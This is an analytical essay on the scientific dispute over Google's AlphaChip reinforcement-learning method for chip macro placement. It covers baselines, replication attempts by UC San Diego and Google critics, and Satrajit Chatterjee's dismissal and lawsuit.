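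The paper gives few details of how the engineers worked. They revised each layout many times over "several months", guided by a commercial design tool. The preprint gives the period as "several weeks", and the 2021 paper also gives several weeks for a TPU block that it pictures. AlphaChip's layout of that block used 55.42 m of wire, 3% less than the engineers' 57.07 m. In his slides, Groeneveld put "?!?" after a figure of six weeks for manual placement. Markov points out that the paper does not report how many people worked on a block, how experienced they were, or whether the time includes waiting and changes to the circuit itself. The quality of the layouts is therefore easier to compare than the time they took.

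No commercial automatic placer appears in the table. Google's authors say that the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons, and that AlphaChip beat two such programs in an unpublished test. Markov quotes Google's FAQ for the released code, which describes the "manual" baseline as the work of engineers who had help from commercial automatic placers, so the "human" baseline was partly automatic. Google's authors also argue that a method that beats these engineers should beat the software too, because the engineers' layouts should be at least as good as the software's own if they used it well. That is reasonable, but it depends on which programs the engineers used and how they used them, and Google has not published those details.

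### Six hours and five blocks

The six-hour figure covers only fine-tuning. The paper reports another 48 hours of pre-training, but the abstract doesn't mention it. Markov calls it misleading to leave out training time, since older methods need no training. He adds that AlphaChip's time covers placing only the macros, whereas RePlAce and commercial tools place every component. Google's researchers answer that learning from earlier blocks is the method's key advantage.

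How much this matters depends on the comparison. Pre-training and fine-tuning together take 54 hours, which is still far less than weeks or months of engineering. RePlAce, at under an hour, is faster either way. (The preprint gave 1 to 3.5 hours for RePlAce and 3 to 6 for AlphaChip.)

Markov also found that members of the Google team had shown the same picture of a TPU block in public talks, with the same 55.42 m of wire, but with running times of 12 to 24 hours. *That Chip Has Sailed* does not address this discrepancy. If the longer times are right, the abstract overstates the method's speed, though the method would still be much faster than the engineers.

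A more serious limitation is that the paper gives results for only five blocks. Mirhoseini and colleagues describe these as unseen blocks, separate from the 20 they used for pre-training, so Markov seems to have misread the paper when he complains that it covers only five of the 20 available blocks. Results on the training blocks would have been weaker evidence. But Mirhoseini and colleagues don't say how they chose the five, and Markov has since accused them of cherry-picking, which they deny.

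Five blocks are also too few to settle close comparisons. AlphaChip beats the engineers on WNS on all five, but if the two were equally good, one of them would win all five by chance one time in 16. Timing also varies between runs. Markov cites repeated runs of Google's released code on Ariane in which the standard deviation of TNS was 57% of its average. On that evidence, neither AlphaChip's lower TNS on Block 1 nor its higher TNS on Block 5 means much by itself. The paper reports no repeated runs for the measures in its main table.

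Nobody outside Google can repeat the comparison, because the TPU blocks are confidential. The paper doesn't give the number, sizes or shapes of the macros in each block. Google's authors point out that they also reported results on Ariane, which is public, but they used it to compare pre-trained and untrained versions of AlphaChip. The paper therefore contains no comparison with any other method on a public circuit.

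### What the reviewers asked for

According to Markov, *Nature*'s peer-review file shows that Reviewer #3 asked for results on the ICCAD 2004 benchmarks, a set of 17 public circuits that originated at IBM. Markov has a stake in the benchmarks because he released them with a doctoral student. The published paper has no results on these benchmarks.

Reviewer #3 was Kahng, who later led the San Diego group's tests. Kahng says in *For the Record* that he reviewed the paper between November 2020 and March 2021. In their second revision, the authors confirmed his understanding that Google had used the method for the TPU v5, and added a statement that the code would be available on reasonable request. Kahng gave weight to both points, and considered the promise of code more than researchers in the field usually offer. Markov reports that the authors also assured the reviewers that nothing moved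 the macros after AlphaChip had placed them, which he takes as confirmation that the macros stayed on the coarse grid.

The reviews were not public at first. An editor told Kahng that the authors had opted out of publishing them, which Kahng attributes to confidential information in one of the authors' replies. The review file was public by 22 April 2022. Google released its code in January 2022, seven months after the paper came out. A year after publication, Kahng wrote that the paper and code together were still not enough to implement the method in full, because steps such as netlist preparation were missing. The San Diego group still described the data and code as incomplete in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023).

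Every figure in the main table, for all three methods, was already in the April 2020 preprint. Yet when the paper appeared, Goldie and Mirhoseini wrote that its methods "improve on" those they had described in 2020. The table can't show such an improvement, and AlphaChip's figures probably come from the older version of the method. The text around the table did change during the review. For example, the stated number of annealing runs per block went from 128 in the preprint to 80 in the paper, but the average gaps of 14.4% and 24.1% stayed the same.

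### A test on public circuits

Later in 2021, Jiang and colleagues at Google and the University of Texas at Austin published a comparison on public circuits. They chose nine circuits from a 2015 placement contest and edited them, removing blocked areas and allowing every macro to move. They did not use the ICCAD set, and they excluded another well-known set because it lacks data about the manufacturing process and so mostly tests wirelength.

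One comparison used macro positions from three sources: the original layouts, DREAMPlace, and AlphaChip with DREAMPlace as its standard-cell placer. In each case a commercial tool then placed the standard cells and did the global routing. On average, DREAMPlace's layouts had 9% more wirelength than AlphaChip's, and the original layouts had 6% more. AlphaChip's wirelength was shorter than DREAMPlace's on seven of the nine circuits and shorter than the original layout's on five. Its largest advantage was on a matrix multiplier, where its wirelength was 17% shorter than in either of the other two layouts.

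The congestion results are less clear. Averaged over the nine circuits, AlphaChip had lower vertical congestion than DREAMPlace (1.6 against 2.4) but slightly higher horizontal congestion (2.5 against 2.4). On another matrix multiplier, AlphaChip had the longest wires and by far the worst horizontal congestion, 4.52 against 0.28 for the original layout.

These circuits are small, with four to seven macros each, whereas a TPU block can have hundreds. Jiang and colleagues themselves call them "relatively simple". DREAMPlace is also a fairly weak baseline here. Google's researchers had explained in the *Nature* paper that they did not compare AlphaChip with it because it mainly places standard cells, not macros. Jiang and colleagues did not report timing or power, or include annealing or a commercial macro placer.

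## The challenge from inside Google

Google employees with access to the TPU blocks and the internal code were the first to test the *Nature* paper's baselines. Their manuscript, "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement", reported that both simulated annealing and RePlAce beat AlphaChip. Google refused to let them publish it, and in March 2022 it dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineering manager who had co-written it.

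Many details of the dispute come from Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), filed in his lawsuit against Google. He swore that it was true, but it is one party's account, and he makes many of its allegations only "upon information and belief". It also contains at least one error. The 2020 preprint includes a block-by-block comparison with simulated annealing, but Chatterjee writes that it had none.

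### Tests before the Nature paper

Chatterjee has a doctorate in computer science, specializing in chip-design software, and worked at Intel before he joined Google in 2018. His team had to judge whether AlphaChip, which Google employees then called Morpheus, could become a commercial product.

In May 2020 Google compared AlphaChip with its own engineers and two commercial placement programs on 20 TPU blocks. According to *That Chip Has Sailed*, the engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with 4 ties.

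Chatterjee criticizes what appears to be the same study, since it also had 20 blocks and AlphaChip came first on 13. He alleges that eight variants of AlphaChip produced those 13 wins, and that its developers had customized it for individual blocks while the commercial programs ran on default settings. Cadence's macro placer, CMP, failed in more than a third of its runs, and he says the AlphaChip team counted these failures as losses without investigating them. His own team concluded that the commercial programs were "competitive with Morpheus" and sometimes beat the engineers.

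Both accounts could be true, because blind judging doesn't correct for unequal preparation. If CMP failed on seven of the 20 blocks and AlphaChip was credited with a win on each, AlphaChip would still lead without those blocks, but by 6–4 instead of 13–4, or by 8–1 instead of 15–1, depending on which of the two programs was CMP.

Chatterjee's team also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing. On 13 October 2020 he sent the results to Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, who headed Google's research division and was the most senior author on the AlphaChip papers. He wrote that annealing "seems to reliably outperform" reinforcement learning. Pre-training helped AlphaChip, but the team had not checked whether the network was just repeating layouts it had found for the same blocks during training.

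A second study, in March 2021, was intended to reconcile the two teams. This time annealing and reinforcement learning scored similarly on most blocks, but annealing did better on crowded blocks and took less time. Chatterjee reports that Joe Jiang, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, repeated the experiments and got consistent results.

This result is milder than the one from October, but even a draw is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* paper, in which annealing clearly lost. The journal's reviewers were still evaluating the paper that month, and Chatterjee believes that Google never showed them his team's data.

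### What the manuscript tested

Chatterjee and three other Google employees, including Sungmin Bae and Amir Yazdanbakhsh, began the manuscript in June 2021, the month the *Nature* paper came out. Researchers from outside Google joined them. The other authors were M.-C. Kim, M. Woo and Igor Markov.

They used 20 TPU blocks and the 17 public IBM circuits that a *Nature* reviewer had asked for. The IBM circuits are a harder test than Ariane in one respect, because they are tightly packed and their macros vary widely in size.

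The *Nature* paper's annealing program used swaps, short shifts and flips. The manuscript's version, built on the same code, added "move", which can take a single macro a long way across the block, and "shuffle", which rearranges several macros. It also started from a better layout, with the macros arranged in a spiral or packed greedily one after another. Markov's *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) adds that annealing and reinforcement learning had equal computing power.

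In the manuscript's main result, six hours of annealing beat AlphaChip, even though AlphaChip had 48 hours of pre-training and six hours of fine-tuning. AlphaChip was pre-trained on the same blocks it was later tested on, which should have favoured it because the network could remember good layouts. Google's researchers, by contrast, had kept their test blocks out of pre-training. According to Markov, pre-training made little difference at best.

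RePlAce did better still. In the reported results, its wirelength was 26% better than AlphaChip's, and it used about 100,000 times less computation. A 100,000th of the 1,920 CPU-hours that the *Nature* paper allowed for fine-tuning is little more than a minute on one processor. These results came from RePlAce's fast mode, so its slower, high-quality mode might have widened the gap.

On ibm10, one of the IBM circuits, AlphaChip's layout had a wirelength of 44.1 and RePlAce's had 27.5, so AlphaChip needed 60% more wire. A likely reason for the gap between the two methods is that AlphaChip's coarse grid forces small macros apart even when they would fit side by side, while RePlAce has no such grid. The grid should matter less on a block whose macros are all about as large as a grid cell, so the gap on ibm10 may not carry over to TPU blocks.

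Goldie and Mirhoseini have objected that the IBM circuits are out of date. Markov answers that shrinking a circuit to a newer manufacturing process shortens the wires of every layout by the same factor, so the ranking by wirelength stays the same. He is right about wirelength, but congestion and timing don't scale so simply. The manuscript can't settle which method makes better chips, because it includes no measurements of power or timing for finished layouts and no comparison of AlphaChip with human engineers or commercial software.

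The comparison with annealing is more damaging to the *Nature* paper than the one with RePlAce. "Stronger Baselines" and the *Nature* paper both judged annealing only by estimates, so their comparisons are on similar terms. If the figures in "Stronger Baselines" are right, annealing lost in the *Nature* paper because the version tested there was weak.

### Google's answer

The manuscript's authors asked for permission to publish on 1 November 2021. Jay Yagnik, a vice-president in Google's research division, set up a committee to decide. The committee, chaired by Jon Orwant, refused. Google's researchers date its decision to February 2022, while Chatterjee says he heard of it on 23 March.

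*That Chip Has Sailed* quotes a sworn declaration in which Orwant said the manuscript's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". He added that another group had independently reproduced AlphaChip's results on the original data, which cast doubt on the manuscript's much weaker figures for reinforcement learning. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean say they also gave the committee one-line scripts that produced significantly better AlphaChip results than the manuscript's, and that these results beat its improved annealing program. They write that they still don't know how the manuscript's numbers were produced.

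This is a serious objection, because a comparison is unreliable if one of the two methods was not running properly. But the two parts of Google's answer aren't equally strong. Reproducing AlphaChip's original results shows that the method works as reported, but not that it was compared with a good annealing program. The scripts would address that point if they beat the stronger annealing program on the same circuits with the same computing power, but *That Chip Has Sailed* gives no scores from them and doesn't name the circuits.

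*Stronger Baselines* also left out one step of Google's procedure. Markov writes that it followed the description in the *Nature* paper, which did not mention the rough initial placement that Google used to balance its clusters. Leaving it out may have made the AlphaChip results in *Stronger Baselines* worse. Google's researchers have since reported that they can do without the initial placement, though in that test they changed a setting of the clustering program to keep the clusters balanced.

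Google calls the committee independent. Chatterjee disputes this because Orwant's chain of command led to Dean, and Yagnik reported to Dean directly. If Chatterjee is right about the reporting lines, the committee was judging a challenge to a paper that its chair's superior had helped write. That is a good reason to want a review from outside Google, but it doesn't show that the committee was wrong about the experiments.

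### What outsiders can check

Only a leaked copy of the manuscript is public, and it has no date or author list. Chatterjee says that it is an authentic but older draft, and that he did not leak it. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues say in their slides that it appeared on 28 March 2022. The manuscript's annealing code is not public, so the San Diego group wrote its own version and later released it.

Google's released code does not include the annealing program from the *Nature* paper. Orwant's declaration is in the public court file.

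Anyone can therefore run AlphaChip, RePlAce and a new annealing program on the 17 IBM circuits. Such a test can't repeat the manuscript's experiments exactly, because those experiments used an internal version of Google's code, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Nobody outside Google can check the results on the 20 confidential TPU blocks, including those on pre-training. Google could resolve part of the disagreement without revealing any of its chips by publishing the scripts and their scores on the IBM circuits.

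### The alleged fraud

Chatterjee came to believe that Google's claims for AlphaChip were fraudulent. His argument rested partly on a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million that Google was discussing with a seller of chip-design software, which he calls "Company S". He feared that Company S would sign because it thought Google had technology that could make Company S's products obsolete. He also argued that exaggerated claims could mislead Alphabet's shareholders.

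As evidence, Chatterjee quotes emails from September 2020 about what to tell Company S after a joint study. Goldie wrote that the team had no evidence on whether AlphaChip worked beyond TPU blocks, and that it seemed "safest not to make claims either way". She suggested saying that Google did not want to focus on turning AlphaChip into a product, and expected Company S to assume from this that AlphaChip was not so much better than its own program. Chatterjee takes this as a deliberate attempt to withhold information. But expecting the company to draw that unflattering conclusion fits poorly with a plan to make it overestimate the technology.

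Chatterjee further weakened the allegation in June 2021, when he wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he and his former manager had already shared the gist of their findings with Company S, with the AlphaChip team's agreement. By his own account, then, Company S had heard about the unfavourable results. He had argued in November 2020 that fraud would very likely have taken place if his team had not prevented it.

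Chatterjee's colleagues disagreed about his conduct as well as the science. In an email discussion that November, two senior researchers accused him of undermining the project or his colleagues. Eli Collins, a vice-president of product management, replied that he saw neither cheating nor bullying. He thought the researchers were "excited about their early results" and had perhaps hyped them, and that a sceptic, apparently Chatterjee, had a rational worry about overselling to a partner.

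### The dismissal and the lawsuit

Five months later, on 15 April 2021, Collins gave Chatterjee a written warning for "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct" and for an unprofessional tone. The warning lowered his performance rating and accused him of calling AlphaChip a "train wreck" and a "tire fire", which he denies.

When the committee turned down the manuscript in March 2022, Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Pichai and Alphabet's board. Google then dismissed him. His complaint gives the date as 23 May 2022, but this must be a mistake because he sued on 6 May. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) puts the dismissal in March. If only the month is wrong, Google dismissed him on 23 March, the day he learned of the committee's decision.

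According to Chatterjee, Google has acknowledged that it dismissed him for making baseless allegations of fraud. If so, both sides agreed that he was fired over the allegations, and their dispute was about whether the law protected him when he made them. Chatterjee also alleges that Google punished Yazdanbakhsh by denying him a promotion, and that Yazdanbakhsh's manager cited the time he had spent on the manuscript.

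By 2023 two claims remained in the lawsuit, whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination, after Google had others dismissed. California's whistleblower law protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. Chatterjee could therefore have won without proving fraud, as long as his suspicion was reasonable and contributed to his firing.

Google asked the court to throw out the remaining claims, arguing that the case was about "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips". Judge Frederick Chung refused in a tentative ruling in July 2023. According to Bloomberg, he found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google retaliated against him for refusing to take part in an unlawful act. Chung also rejected the idea that an internal personnel matter can't involve a report of unlawful conduct.

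Chung's refusal to dismiss the case let Chatterjee try to prove his claims, but it didn't decide whether AlphaChip worked or whether anyone had committed fraud. In California, a motion to dismiss usually takes the form of a demurrer, which tests whether the facts in a complaint would justify a legal claim if they were true. Richardson (2024), a California judge ruling on an unrelated case, explains that a demurrer can challenge only defects visible in the complaint or in material the court may accept without proof. The judge doesn't hear witnesses or weigh evidence at that stage.

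A trial might have resolved a contradiction about what Chatterjee told Courtney Laster, who investigated complaints about him for Google's Employee Relations department. *That Chip Has Sailed* quotes a sworn declaration from June 2022 in which Laster reported that Chatterjee suspected fraud but said he "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". Chatterjee swore in his legal complaint that he had never said this and that he had extensive evidence. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean go further than Laster when they write that Chatterjee admitted having "no reason to believe fraud occurred", because a person can have a reason to suspect fraud without having evidence that proves it.

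Google and Chatterjee settled the lawsuit in May 2024. The settlement did not establish whether the allegations of fraud and retaliation were true or whether Google had been right to dismiss him.

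## Whether the UC San Diego group ran Google's method

In its 2023 tests, the San Diego group ran the code that Google had released but did not follow the whole procedure in the *Nature* paper. It skipped pre-training, used less hardware than Google had, and chose circuits for older manufacturing processes. By 2025 the group had changed most of these conditions, and it still ranked AlphaChip below annealing and human engineers.

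Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng led the work. They presented *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* as an invited paper at a conference on chip layout in March 2023. Google's authors point out that invited papers there don't go through peer review. An IEEE journal on chip-design software received the follow-up, *An Updated Assessment*, in March 2025 and accepted it on 6 December, after two rounds of peer review.

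After reviewing the *Nature* paper, Kahng at first drew attention to it with a commentary for the journal in which, he later said, he invited replication of "a potentially groundbreaking work". But he also helped develop RePlAce, one of the programs AlphaChip competes with, so he was not neutral.

### The closed part of the code

Google's repository contains the learning agent's source code, but it supplies only a compiled program for the two functions that place the clusters of standard cells and compute the proxy cost. Anyone can run this program, but its formulas are very hard to read. Google's authors say they compiled the functions for speed, and that the San Diego group had no need to reverse-engineer them.

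The group only had to call the compiled program to run AlphaChip. But the network is trained to minimize the proxy cost, which the *Nature* paper did not describe clearly enough for anyone to reproduce. The group's own annealing program also had to minimize the same cost.

TILOS AI Institute's *Our Progress*, the project's log, shows how the group worked out the formulas in the summer of 2022. The group started with wirelength, then did density, and finished congestion on 25 August, after a review with Mustafa Yazgan, one of the *Nature* paper's authors. For one layout of Ariane, Google's program gave a congestion of 3.38572989 and the group's formula gave 3.38572993.

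Along the way, the group found that the released code differed from the published description.

| | *Nature* paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A netlist | A netlist with a position for every component |
| Weight of congestion | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Weight of density | 0.01 | 1.0 (Google engineers advised 0.5) |
| Congestion score | Average of the most crowded 10% | Average of the most crowded 5% |
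| Links between components | Weaker with each register in between | Direct connections only |
| Position of clusters | Centres of grid cells | Anywhere in the block |

The group regards the difference between 5% and 10% as minor, but the weights matter much more. In the 2023 tests on Ariane, AlphaChip's layouts had an average wirelength of 0.106, density of 0.528 and congestion of 1.047. Wirelength would make up 87% of the cost with the weights in the *Nature* paper, but it makes up 12% with the weights Google's engineers recommended. In the earlier example with three macros, a congestion weight of 0.5 would give the corner layout, rather than the row, the higher reward. Someone who rebuilt the method from the published text alone would have trained the network for a very different goal.

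The links between components could also affect the results. The number of registers between two macros gives the network information about timing, but the released code doesn't count them. If Google's internal version still does, outsiders who use the released code are testing a weaker method.

### The 2023 findings

The group tested AlphaChip on three open-source designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, each in a 45 nm and a 12 nm version. Simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of the six cases and produced shorter wires in the finished layout in five, but AlphaChip had better total negative slack (TNS) in four. Cadence's CMP produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in all six. Human engineers beat AlphaChip on almost every measure on BlackParrot and MemPool, which are larger than Ariane. Annealing also reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip on all 17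 IBM circuits. AlphaChip narrowly beat RePlAce on the modern circuits, though RePlAce failed to run on MemPool.

Goldie and Mirhoseini published a statement criticizing the study in March 2023. Two days later, Kahng wrote that the project's FAQ addressed every concern he knew of. *That Chip Has Sailed* gives the Google authors' objections in more detail, and the San Diego group designed its next experiments largely to answer them. The main settings changed as follows.

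| | Google, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's 2024 network, and the group's own |
| Experience collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Length of training | Up to six hours of fine-tuning | 200 iterations | 400 iterations |
| Manufacturing process | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 7 nm added |

### Pre-training

Google's authors object most strongly to the lack of pre-training, because they consider learning from earlier blocks the method's key advantage. They compare the San Diego test to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game. The comparison goes too far, because a network trained from scratch still practises on the test circuit for many hours before anyone judges its layout. But the San Diego group did leave out a step that Google had used for every AlphaChip result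 in its main table.

Cheng and colleagues replied that they could not have repeated this step, because Google had released neither its 20 TPU blocks nor the code for pre-training. Google's authors deny the point about the code, writing that pre-training just means running the method on several circuits, which the code has always allowed. The group could therefore have pre-trained a network on public circuits in 2023, but Google's pre-trained network was not available until August 2024.

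Google's repository, which opened in 2022, also gave outsiders a reason to think they could do without pre-training. Google's engineers wrote there that their results when training from scratch were "comparable or better than the reported results in the paper", which came from a pre-trained network. They said they could not publish that network at the time. The San Diego group took the engineers' statement at face value, which seems reasonable.

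The note and the later objection could both be right about Ariane, where pre-training had mostly saved Google time. The note doesn't show that the same is true of larger circuits, where training from scratch may never reach a good layout.

The San Diego group's later experiments give some evidence on this. One compared a network trained from scratch with two pre-trained ones, Google's August 2024 network and one the group had pre-trained itself. The group followed a recipe from Summer Yue and colleagues at Google, pre-training its network on seven variants of the same block made by shifting and mirroring the original. The network trained from scratch took about as long to reach a good layout as the pre-trained ones, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that training from scratch took five times as long. Google's network ended with better layouts than the group's own.

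Pre-training clearly helped on a circuit that the group built from four copies of Ariane, with 532 macros in all. Training from scratch diverged on this circuit, meaning the network got worse instead of settling on a good layout. Training converged when the group first pre-trained a network on six variants of the single and double Ariane, then fine-tuned it on the four-copy circuit. This network's score rose sharply after about 50 hours, then improved by only 4% over the next 125. Google's network started from a lower score on this circuit but finished with a higher one.

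This result supports Google's objection. Without pre-training, AlphaChip could not place the fourfold Ariane, and a network trained on 20 different TPU blocks did better than one trained only on circuits closely related to the test circuit. A test without pre-training can therefore underrate the method on large blocks. Even with pre-training, though, annealing still found a better layout of the fourfold Ariane with far less computation.

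Pre-training sometimes failed. On MemPool, which has 324 macros, the group tried five sets of variants in the 45 nm version. Pre-training converged with three or four variants and diverged with five or seven. In the 12 nm version, it diverged with all five sets. Pre-training on one circuit at a time worked for the single and double Ariane but not for the fourfold one.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a more varied training set makes pre-training diverge. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because they divided a fixed total of about 252 experience collectors among the variants, so each variant had 84 collectors in a set of three but only 36 in a set of seven. The larger sets may have failed because the network saw too few layouts of each variant, and the group asks how much more computing power would have helped. The fourfold Ariane had all 252 collectors and still diverged, so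 the size of the circuit also seems to matter. Outside users would find it harder than it sounds to follow Google's advice to pre-train on their own blocks.

### Hardware and training time

Google's authors complain that the 2023 study used one-twentieth as many experience collectors and half as many GPUs as Google had. They write that using less hardware is likely to make the layouts worse or require "running for considerably longer".

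The San Diego group has a good defence of its use of eight GPUs. Yue and colleagues attributed the better results of an eight-GPU set-up mainly to its batch size, the number of examples the network learns from in each update. A batch of 1,024 made training more stable, and they recommended it to outside users. The San Diego group used that batch size, which is also the one in the *Nature* paper. Google's own instructions for reproducing its Ariane result also use eight GPUs. Using 16 would probably have made each update faster but not much better.

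Having fewer collectors slows training, because the learner has to wait for new layouts. On Ariane, the group measured 0.9 training steps per second in its own run, compared with 2.3 in a run Google had posted online. Google's run took 14 hours, so the group allowed its own run 2.6 times as long, or about 36 hours.

That was a fair correction for Ariane, but the group then gave every circuit the same 200 iterations. BlackParrot has 220 macros and more than six times as many standard cells as Ariane, and MemPool has more than twenty times as many. Google's researchers examined the training curves the group published for four of its six cases. On the 12 nm versions of BlackParrot and MemPool, the network was still improving when training stopped. In the other two cases, the curves jumped in the wrong direction after 100,000 to 130,000 steps, and the network had not recovered by the end.

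Google's objection is sound for these four cases. Longer training might have improved the layouts, though the curves don't show by how much, or whether AlphaChip would have beaten annealing.

For the 2025 study, the group used 256 collectors, after finding that more added little speed. It also doubled the training to 400 iterations and repeated failed runs before concluding that the method did not converge on a given circuit. The 400-iteration limit is still arbitrary, but more training time alone might not have helped with the fourfold Ariane, because the network diverged.

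### Old manufacturing processes

Google's authors also object that 45 nm and 12 nm circuits don't represent modern chips well. Below about 10 nm, factories often have to print one layer of metal in several passes, which restricts where the wires can go. Congestion then becomes a problem at a lower density. Google developed AlphaChip for processes of 7 nm and below, and its authors say older processes may need different weights for congestion and density. They add that Google's engineers told the San Diego group this before publication and that the group ignored the advice.

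The group did try other weights, at the suggestion of Joe Jiang of Google, but only on two of the IBM circuits. It compared the weights from the *Nature* paper, the defaults in the code, and the ones Google's engineers had recommended. Annealing beat AlphaChip on proxy cost with all three. This is some evidence that the choice of weights did not decide the outcome. But the test left out the 45 nm and 12 nm designs, and it can't show which weights lead to the best finished chip, because the IBM circuits lack the data that commercial design software needs.

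In 2025 the group added two kinds of 7 nm circuit. It converted Google's public version of Ariane, designed for a 7 nm factory process at the chipmaker TSMC, into a format that other programs can read, and built the double and fourfold versions from it. For the fourfold version, the group reports only estimated wirelength and proxy cost. It also moved its own designs to ASAP7, an open 7 nm design kit from academia, and took them all the way through routing, but ASAP7 models a process that no factory uses. Still, AlphaChip lost on both kinds of circuit, which makes it hard to blame the 2023 results on old technology alone.

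Google's authors also say that they asked the group more than ten times from February 2024 for the exact 45 nm netlists behind its main table and never received them. The 12 nm circuits were confidential. In her doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision-Making*, Goldie (2025) adds that other researchers had also asked for the test cases without success. The group had published the designs and its scripts, but these were not a full substitute because a slightly different synthesis run can produce a different netlist. The group should have shared the files, since it had criticized Google for withholding data.

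Cheng and colleagues now say that all the code, scripts and data for the 2025 paper are public. They thank Sung-Kyu Lim, his student MinGyu Park, Stephan Held and one of the journal's reviewers for independently replicating their annealing results. They don't mention any outside replication of their AlphaChip runs, which are the ones Google disputes.

### Rewritten code

Google's authors warn that the UC San Diego group's "massive reimplementation" of the method may have introduced errors, and recommend using the released code instead. But the group used Google's code to train AlphaChip and to group the standard cells, and Google's compiled program calculated the proxy costs in the main table. The group's annealing program used its rewritten versions of the cost calculation and the cluster placement. A mistake in those would most likely have made annealing minimize the wrong cost, hurting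 annealing rather than AlphaChip.

Google's engineers had also checked some of the group's work. In August 2022, Jiang looked at the group's layout of Google's Ariane netlist and called it "very close to ours", adding that more resources could improve it. In October, another Google engineer, Guanhang Wu, trained the method inside Google on the group's 45 nm version of Ariane and got similar curves and a similar finished layout. That December, according to the group, Jeff Dean told a machine-learning conference that Kahng's laboratory had "reproduced the results".

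*That Chip Has Sailed* plays down these checks, saying that the engineers merely confirmed that they could train from scratch on one simple circuit, and that the same engineers had raised concerns about hardware and weights. Jiang's remark about resources fits this account. The checks show that the group had installed and run the code correctly, but they don't amount to approval of the whole study.

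Ariane is also an easy circuit. The group took AlphaChip's layouts and randomly swapped macros of the same size. This lengthened the finished wires by 16% on Ariane and 34% on BlackParrot, and the design software could not complete the shuffled MemPool layouts. Agreement between Google and San Diego on Ariane is therefore weak evidence that training went equally well on the harder designs.

### Proxy cost and commercial software

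The 2023 study also tested whether a lower proxy cost leads to a better chip. The group took 15 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with proxy costs below 0.9, finished each one with commercial software, and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their rankings by the final results. The rank correlation was 0.26 for wirelength, 0.20 for WNS and 0.05 for TNS. Of any two layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had the shorter wires about 63% of the time, but the better TNS only about 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

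Google's authors reply that the correlations are weak but mostly positive, and that the group gave no reason for leaving out layouts with costs above 0.9. Restricting a sample to similar layouts does tend to lower a correlation, so the proxy cost may be quite good at separating bad layouts from good ones. But AlphaChip has to choose among good layouts at the end of its training, and the proxy cost gave it little guidance about their timing, at least on this circuit.

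Google's authors also call it unfair to compare a 2020 method with commercial software that came out years later. The UC San Diego group had used the 2021 version of Cadence's CMP. For the 2025 paper, it also ran the 2019 and 2020 versions, which both predate the *Nature* paper. It left out AutoDMP, a placer that NVIDIA released in 2023, for which the objection was stronger.

### The initial placement

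The group was surprised to learn that Google's code takes as input a netlist whose components already have positions. These rough positions come from physical synthesis, a form of logic synthesis that also estimates where components will go. Kahng saw a script that used them at a meeting at Google in May 2022, and Google released the relevant code on 10 June, a year after the *Nature* paper appeared.

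To find out how much the positions mattered, the group gave AlphaChip useless ones. In three runs on the 45 nm version of Ariane, the group put every component on a single point, in a different place each time. The finished wires were 7% to 10% longer than in a run with proper positions. According to the TILOS AI Institute's log, AlphaChip's wires on this circuit were 4.30 m long with the proper positions, compared with 4.72 m in a human layout. With the useless positions, they were between 4.61 and 4.74 m long, so AlphaChip lost most or all of its lead over the human layout.

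The Google team calls this test contrived. It writes that stacking all the components on one point makes the step that evens out the clusters produce useless ones. In its own test, on a block of the sixth-generation TPU, the team skipped that step and set hMETIS to keep its clusters as equal as possible. The wires were 0.8% shorter than with the initial placement, congestion was the same, and TNS was about 5% worse. The team concludes that the initial placement is unnecessary.

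They also accuse the group of claiming that the learning agent itself used the positions. The 2023 paper doesn't claim this. Cheng and colleagues wrote that the code used the positions when it set up the grid and grouped the cells, before the agent placed anything.

The two tests measured different things. San Diego fed bad positions into a step that relied on them, while Google replaced that step with another. It is quite possible that the released code does worse with bad positions while a slightly different version works well with none.

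Chance may also explain part of the San Diego result. The group compared all three runs with useless positions to the same single run with good ones. When it later trained AlphaChip 18 times on the 45 nm Ariane, with a faster clock, the length of the finished wires had a standard deviation of about 5%. If the single run with good positions was lucky, the benefit of the initial placement would look larger than it was. Google's test has a similar weakness, because Google reported only one pair of results, on one block.

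For the 2025 paper, the group repeated the test with Google's pre-trained network and no longer found the benefit from an initial placement that it had reported in 2023. The group notes that the earlier test used older code, half as many training iterations and a different circuit. Any of these could explain the change. Google therefore seems to be right that AlphaChip does not need an initial placement. The *Nature* paper should still have mentioned the initial placement, because Google used one for the published results and nobody could have repeated the procedure exactly without knowing that.

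### What still differs

The UCSD VLSI CAD Laboratory announced the new experiments on 27 March 2025, with instructions for running its improved annealing program and the latest AlphaChip code. Goldie finished her dissertation in June, before the journal had accepted the paper. The objections in the dissertation repeat those in *That Chip Has Sailed* almost word for word and concern the 2023 study.

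In an appendix to the 2025 paper, Cheng and colleagues list ten criticisms from Google's authors and say that no gap remains on any of them. That claim is too strong, because they still trained on eight GPUs, although this is probably the least important difference given Google's own advice about batch size.

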